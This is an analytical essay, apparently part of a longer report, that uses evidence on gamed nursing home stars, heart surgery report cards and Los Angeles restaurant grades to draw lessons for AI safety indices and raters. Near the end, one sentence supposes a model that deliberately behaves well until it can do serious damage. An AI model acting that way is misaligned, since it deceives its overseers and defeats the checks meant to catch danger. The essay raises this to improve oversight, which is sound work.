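One condition that does carry over to AI companies is that some improvements cost far less than others. Chatterji and Toffel's results suggest that bad grades will mostly prompt the cheap ones. A cheap improvement to a factory's emissions still reduces pollution, but an AI company that publishes another document to raise its grade may not reduce risk at all.

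## Public report cards for hospitals, nursing homes and restaurants

Researchers could test whether environmental ratings changed what firms did because American factories have to report their toxic emissions. Payroll records, deaths and hospital admissions allow similar tests of public ratings for nursing homes, heart surgeons and restaurants. In each case the published results improved or looked good, but researchers later found that these results overstated the benefit to residents, patients or diners.

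### Nursing home stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the American public insurance scheme for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. The rating has three parts.

| Part of the rating | Original source of evidence | Source now |
|---|---|---|
| Health inspections | Inspectors' visits | Inspectors' visits |
| Staffing | The home's own report | Payroll records |
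| Quality measures, such as the share of residents with pressure sores | The home's own report | Largely the home's own report |

CMS starts with a nursing home's inspection stars and adds or subtracts stars for the other two parts of the rating. Only the top 10% of homes in each state can get five stars for inspections, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services*. But Brookings' *Five star ratings for sub par service* points out that under the original system, a home with three inspection stars could reach five overall through the data it reported itself.

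Those two extra stars are worth money to a home. Brookings (2016) cites a study in which five-star homes' market share rose by more than 6% after CMS released the ratings, while one-star homes' share fell by 8%. In an example from Fordham University, a home's profit rose from $10.79 to $19.80 per patient per day when it went from three stars to five.

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, looked for inflated self-reports at 1,219 Californian nursing homes between 2009 and 2013. If the self-reports were accurate, homes with the best ones should also tend to do well in inspections. But according to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*, the researchers found little correlation between self-reports and inspection results, either at the time or later.

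To estimate how many homes were inflating their reports, Han and colleagues first identified a group that showed no sign of it. According to the research foundation NIHCM, they used this group to build a model that predicted the highest rating each other home could be expected to earn. They counted a home as a likely inflator if its actual rating exceeded that prediction. Between 6% and 8.5% of the homes, or roughly 73 to 104, met this test. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* reports that the problem was worse among larger and for-profit homes.

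This method would wrongly flag a home that had hired many more nurses than its finances and record suggested. It would also miss a home that exaggerated but stayed within its predicted range, and small exaggerations are probably the most common kind. The estimate is therefore better evidence that inflation happened than of how widespread it was.

### What the payroll records showed

CMS has collected payroll data from nursing homes since 2016, as the Affordable Care Act requires, and has used it in the star ratings since April 2018 (VUMC, *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, 2019). *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) analysed the data from April 2017 to March 2018, the last year before the ratings used it.

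Nursing home staffing varied widely from day to day, dropped at weekends, and was often below the level CMS expected. Lagasse reported in *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* that more than half of the homes met that level less than 20% of the time. A home could have honestly reported a well-staffed week and left all of this out, but payroll records cover every day of the year.

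The study ended just before the payroll data began to affect ratings, so it can't show whether homes responded by hiring more staff. Even with better data, how to score staffing remained unsettled. CMS now counts average hours per resident and staff turnover, but a home can have a good average and still be short of nurses on Sundays. *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*, a 2024 simulation covering 13,641 homes, found that adding a measure of day-to-day variation would change the staffing rating of 21% of them.

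Nursing homes still report most of the quality measures themselves. The 2023 article *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites two national studies that found substantial underreporting of at least some problems. Of the 10,676 homes sampled in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2020), 49.5% had five stars for quality measures and 3.5% had one star. These ratings don't prove that homes inflate their results, because CMS may simply have made five stars easier to earn for quality measures than for inspections, where it limits the number of five-star ratings. Either way, families can't learn much from a top rating that about half of the sampled homes received.

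Even the inspection stars can hide a bad record on complaints. They combine routine inspections with complaint investigations, but *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* (2023) found that the combined rating mostly follows the routine inspections, so a home that does well on those can still get a good rating. In January 2026, *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* concluded that the star system as a whole was an unreliable measure of performance.

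The Future of Life Institute publishes AI companies' survey answers without checking them, much as CMS did with nursing homes before 2018. The nursing home case suggests that raters should ask for records a company keeps for other purposes, such as invoices from outside testers or the payroll of its safety team, because faking these is harder than writing a flattering answer.

A rater wouldn't have to check every answer. Suppose a company has embellished five of its 35 survey answers, and the rater asks for proof of five answers chosen at random. The rater has about a 56% chance of picking at least one embellished answer. If the rater also published what it found, many companies would probably be more careful. But checking answers can't reveal a problem that the survey doesn't cover.

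### Heart surgery report cards

Audited data can still mislead if the people being rated can choose which cases count. In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons that November.

Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise surgeons who took the hardest cases would look the worst. But examining a patient can reveal signs of danger that no database records, so surgeons can improve their adjusted death rates by turning down patients who are sicker than their records suggest. Even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of the list, which discourages surgeons from accepting risky patients. In one survey, 63% of heart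 surgeons said they accepted only healthier patients because of the report cards.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this using Medicare records of nearly all older Americans who had a heart attack or bypass surgery between 1987 and 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured how ill patients had been by hospital spending on them in the year before admission.

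| Change in patients' earlier hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

Costs for heart attack patients rose at about the same rate everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, surgeons began operating on patients who had needed less hospital care. After accounting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that, because of the report cards, the patients who received bypass surgery were 4% to 5% less ill by this measure.

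The design depends on heart attack patients, because hospitals have little choice about whom they admit in an emergency and many of these patients could benefit from surgery. Dranove and colleagues followed all of them, whether or not they had an operation, which let them see what happened to people whom surgeons turned away.

After the report cards, operations started later, and the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Patients who had been in hospital became 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points less likely to get angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon.

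The healthier patients gained a little. Among the sicker ones, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points (the average for all heart attack patients was 9.4%). Second heart attacks also became more common. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because mortality among the sicker patients rose clearly under only one of two assumptions about when the report cards took effect. Hospital spending rose by about 4%.

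Missed procedures alone could hardly explain such a large estimate of harm. Fewer than two in every hundred of the sicker patients missed out on angioplasty, yet about two more in every hundred came back with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals also became more cautious and slower with these patients in ways the data don't show. The evidence that surgeons avoided difficult cases is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much harm this did.

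### Why the published death rate fell

Earlier studies had reached a much more favorable conclusion. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that mortality among New York's bypass patients fell after the report cards were introduced. Dranove and colleagues also found that mortality within a year was about one percentage point lower when they looked only at patients who had surgery, but they attribute this to which patients were chosen for surgery rather than to better surgery.

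An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a region has 100 healthier and 100 sicker heart patients, and surgeons can operate on only 100 of them. Two percent of the healthier patients die whether or not they have surgery. Of the sicker patients, 10% die with surgery and 20% without it. The official records don't show which group a patient belongs to.

| | Before report cards | After report cards |
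|---|---|---|
| Operations on healthier patients | 50 | 80 |
| Operations on sicker patients | 50 | 20 |
| Published death rate after surgery | 6% | 3.6% |
| Deaths among all 200 patients | 17 | 20 |

The published figure improves by 40% although no surgeon has become more skilled and three more people die.

This doesn't rule out real improvement. Dranove and colleagues cite evidence that a poorly rated hospital changed how it treated patients and that highly rated surgeons gained business. They also found that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Their data cover at most four years after the report cards began, which is too short for weak surgeons to retire or for others to learn. The results come from only two states, though they were broadly similar when the researchers used only neighbouring states for comparison.

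How a report card counts patients may matter more than whether it exists. California and Wisconsin published death rates for everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who had a given operation, so refusing to operate on a patient did not remove that patient from the figures. Dranove and colleagues found no reliable sign that surgeons there avoided sick patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points. California's report card came very late in the study period, so this evidence is only suggestive.

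AI companies can choose their cases too. If an index counts incidents, a company can look safer by keeping its agents away from difficult work, or by using its most dangerous model only internally. Dividing incidents by the number of users would help, but it wouldn't adjust for how hard the work is, and the company knows far more about that than the rater does. An index could at least cover all of a company's models, including internal ones, so that the company can't improve its grade by leaving one out.

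### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results at the door. Within a month of the broadcast, the county passed a law on hygiene grades, and from January 1998 its inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score.

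Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that diners responded to hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C.

Average hygiene scores also rose, from about 75 to about 90, but most of the increase came from changes to the scoring rules. In July 1997, the county removed a part of the score that depended on the inspector's overall impression, which raised the average by about eight points. A second change in March 1998 added two more. Jin and Leslie attributed only 4.4 points, a rise of 5.3%, to cards that restaurants had to display.

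Jin and Leslie saw that inspectors might have become more generous once a low score could drive customers away. They therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors could not influence. Admissions fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, which seemed to confirm that kitchens had become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades afterwards, and officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the debates that later researchers examined.

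### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found another explanation for the drop in illness. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of laboratory-confirmed infections that doctors had to report by law. They found one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in the south of the state around 1994 and appeared to come mainly from a single egg ranch.

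The salmonella outbreak was already fading when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards. Salmonella fell just as much in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
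| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California was largely unaffected by the outbreak, so it had no similar drop. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore made the end of a regional outbreak look like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy at the time, and found an effect of about the same size.

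They also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, but their model assumed that these illnesses and food poisoning followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food poisoning was actually falling there while the other illnesses were rising. Correcting this reduced the estimated effect of the grades when the comparison was with all of California, and eliminated it when the comparison was with Southern California.

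In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They agreed that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and that the corrected model's results were more trustworthy. But they argued that the grades might have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner too, which would hide the effect in a local comparison.

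Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find it implausible that the effect of the grades spread from Los Angeles across Southern California, which covers more than 55,000 square miles. Such an effect should have appeared in Los Angeles first and reached other counties later, but illness fell across the region at the same time, starting about four years before the grades. Their argument is more convincing because the outbreak explains both the timing and the geography.

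The reanalysis doesn't affect Jin and Leslie's findings on revenue and hygiene scores, but it makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. The drop in illness was their main evidence that inspectors had not just become more lenient. Without it, the higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both.

### When graders become lenient

Evidence from other cities gives reason to doubt inspectors' grades. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. New York's grades varied more, but a good score there did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be at a later inspection. Grading also led New York to shift inspectors' time from more serious health hazards to resolving grade disputes.

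Ho found no visible drop in food poisoning after New York introduced letter grades in 2010. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) found that the city's restaurants complied better with food safety rules under the grades, although their revenue did not rise significantly. Because inspectors judge compliance, the improvement in compliance is open to the same doubt as the higher scores in Los Angeles.

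Inspectors can be inconsistent without favouring anyone. They report 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. They can also react to the news. Los Angeles hygiene scores dropped in the month of the television report, and Jin and Leslie presume inspectors had become stricter.

No AI safety index has San Diego's problem of grade inflation yet, since the top grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest edition was a C+. Assessors who work inside AI companies are more likely to grade leniently, because they see the same staff every day and may need the company's goodwill to keep their access.

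A rater could guard against leniency by having a second assessor repeat a random sample of the assessments without seeing the first assessor's conclusions. It could also publish how many companies get each grade, so that readers can see when grades start to bunch at the top. Ho discusses changing the thresholds to counter grade inflation, though an index that did this would have to recalculate its old grades.

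### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The main difference from AI safety indices is that researchers could count the harms in these cases. Dranove and colleagues had records of about 1.8 million heart attack patients. Ho and colleagues could look up salmonella cases for every year since 1964. There is no yearly count of catastrophic harm from AI to check a grade against.

Suppose each of nine companies has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a safety index cuts that to 0.5%. This would be a major success, but it would prevent only one catastrophe every 22 years on average (1 ÷ (9 × 0.005)). Nobody could confirm the benefit from the record soon enough to be useful, and nobody would want to collect data by waiting for catastrophes.

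Even fairly common harms can be hard to use as evidence. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year between 1995 and 1999, but a single outbreak could mislead researchers. Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, and found that hospital admissions varied too much for the trial to reliably detect even a 20% effect.

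AI raters could still check grades against smaller harms, such as leaks of users' data or failures by AI agents at work. But a company good at preventing these may not be good at preventing a catastrophe. A model that deliberately behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage would have an excellent record on small incidents.

AI companies' customers also have weaker reasons to act on a safety grade than diners or patients do. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects their own health, and so does a patient who looks for a better surgeon. An AI catastrophe could harm millions of people who had never used the company's products, so a customer who switched to a safer company would get only a tiny share of the benefit.

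Federal law requires nursing homes to submit payroll records, and restaurants cannot turn inspectors away. The publishers of AI safety indices cannot compel companies to disclose information or admit inspectors, so a company can withhold comparable records and accept a lower grade.
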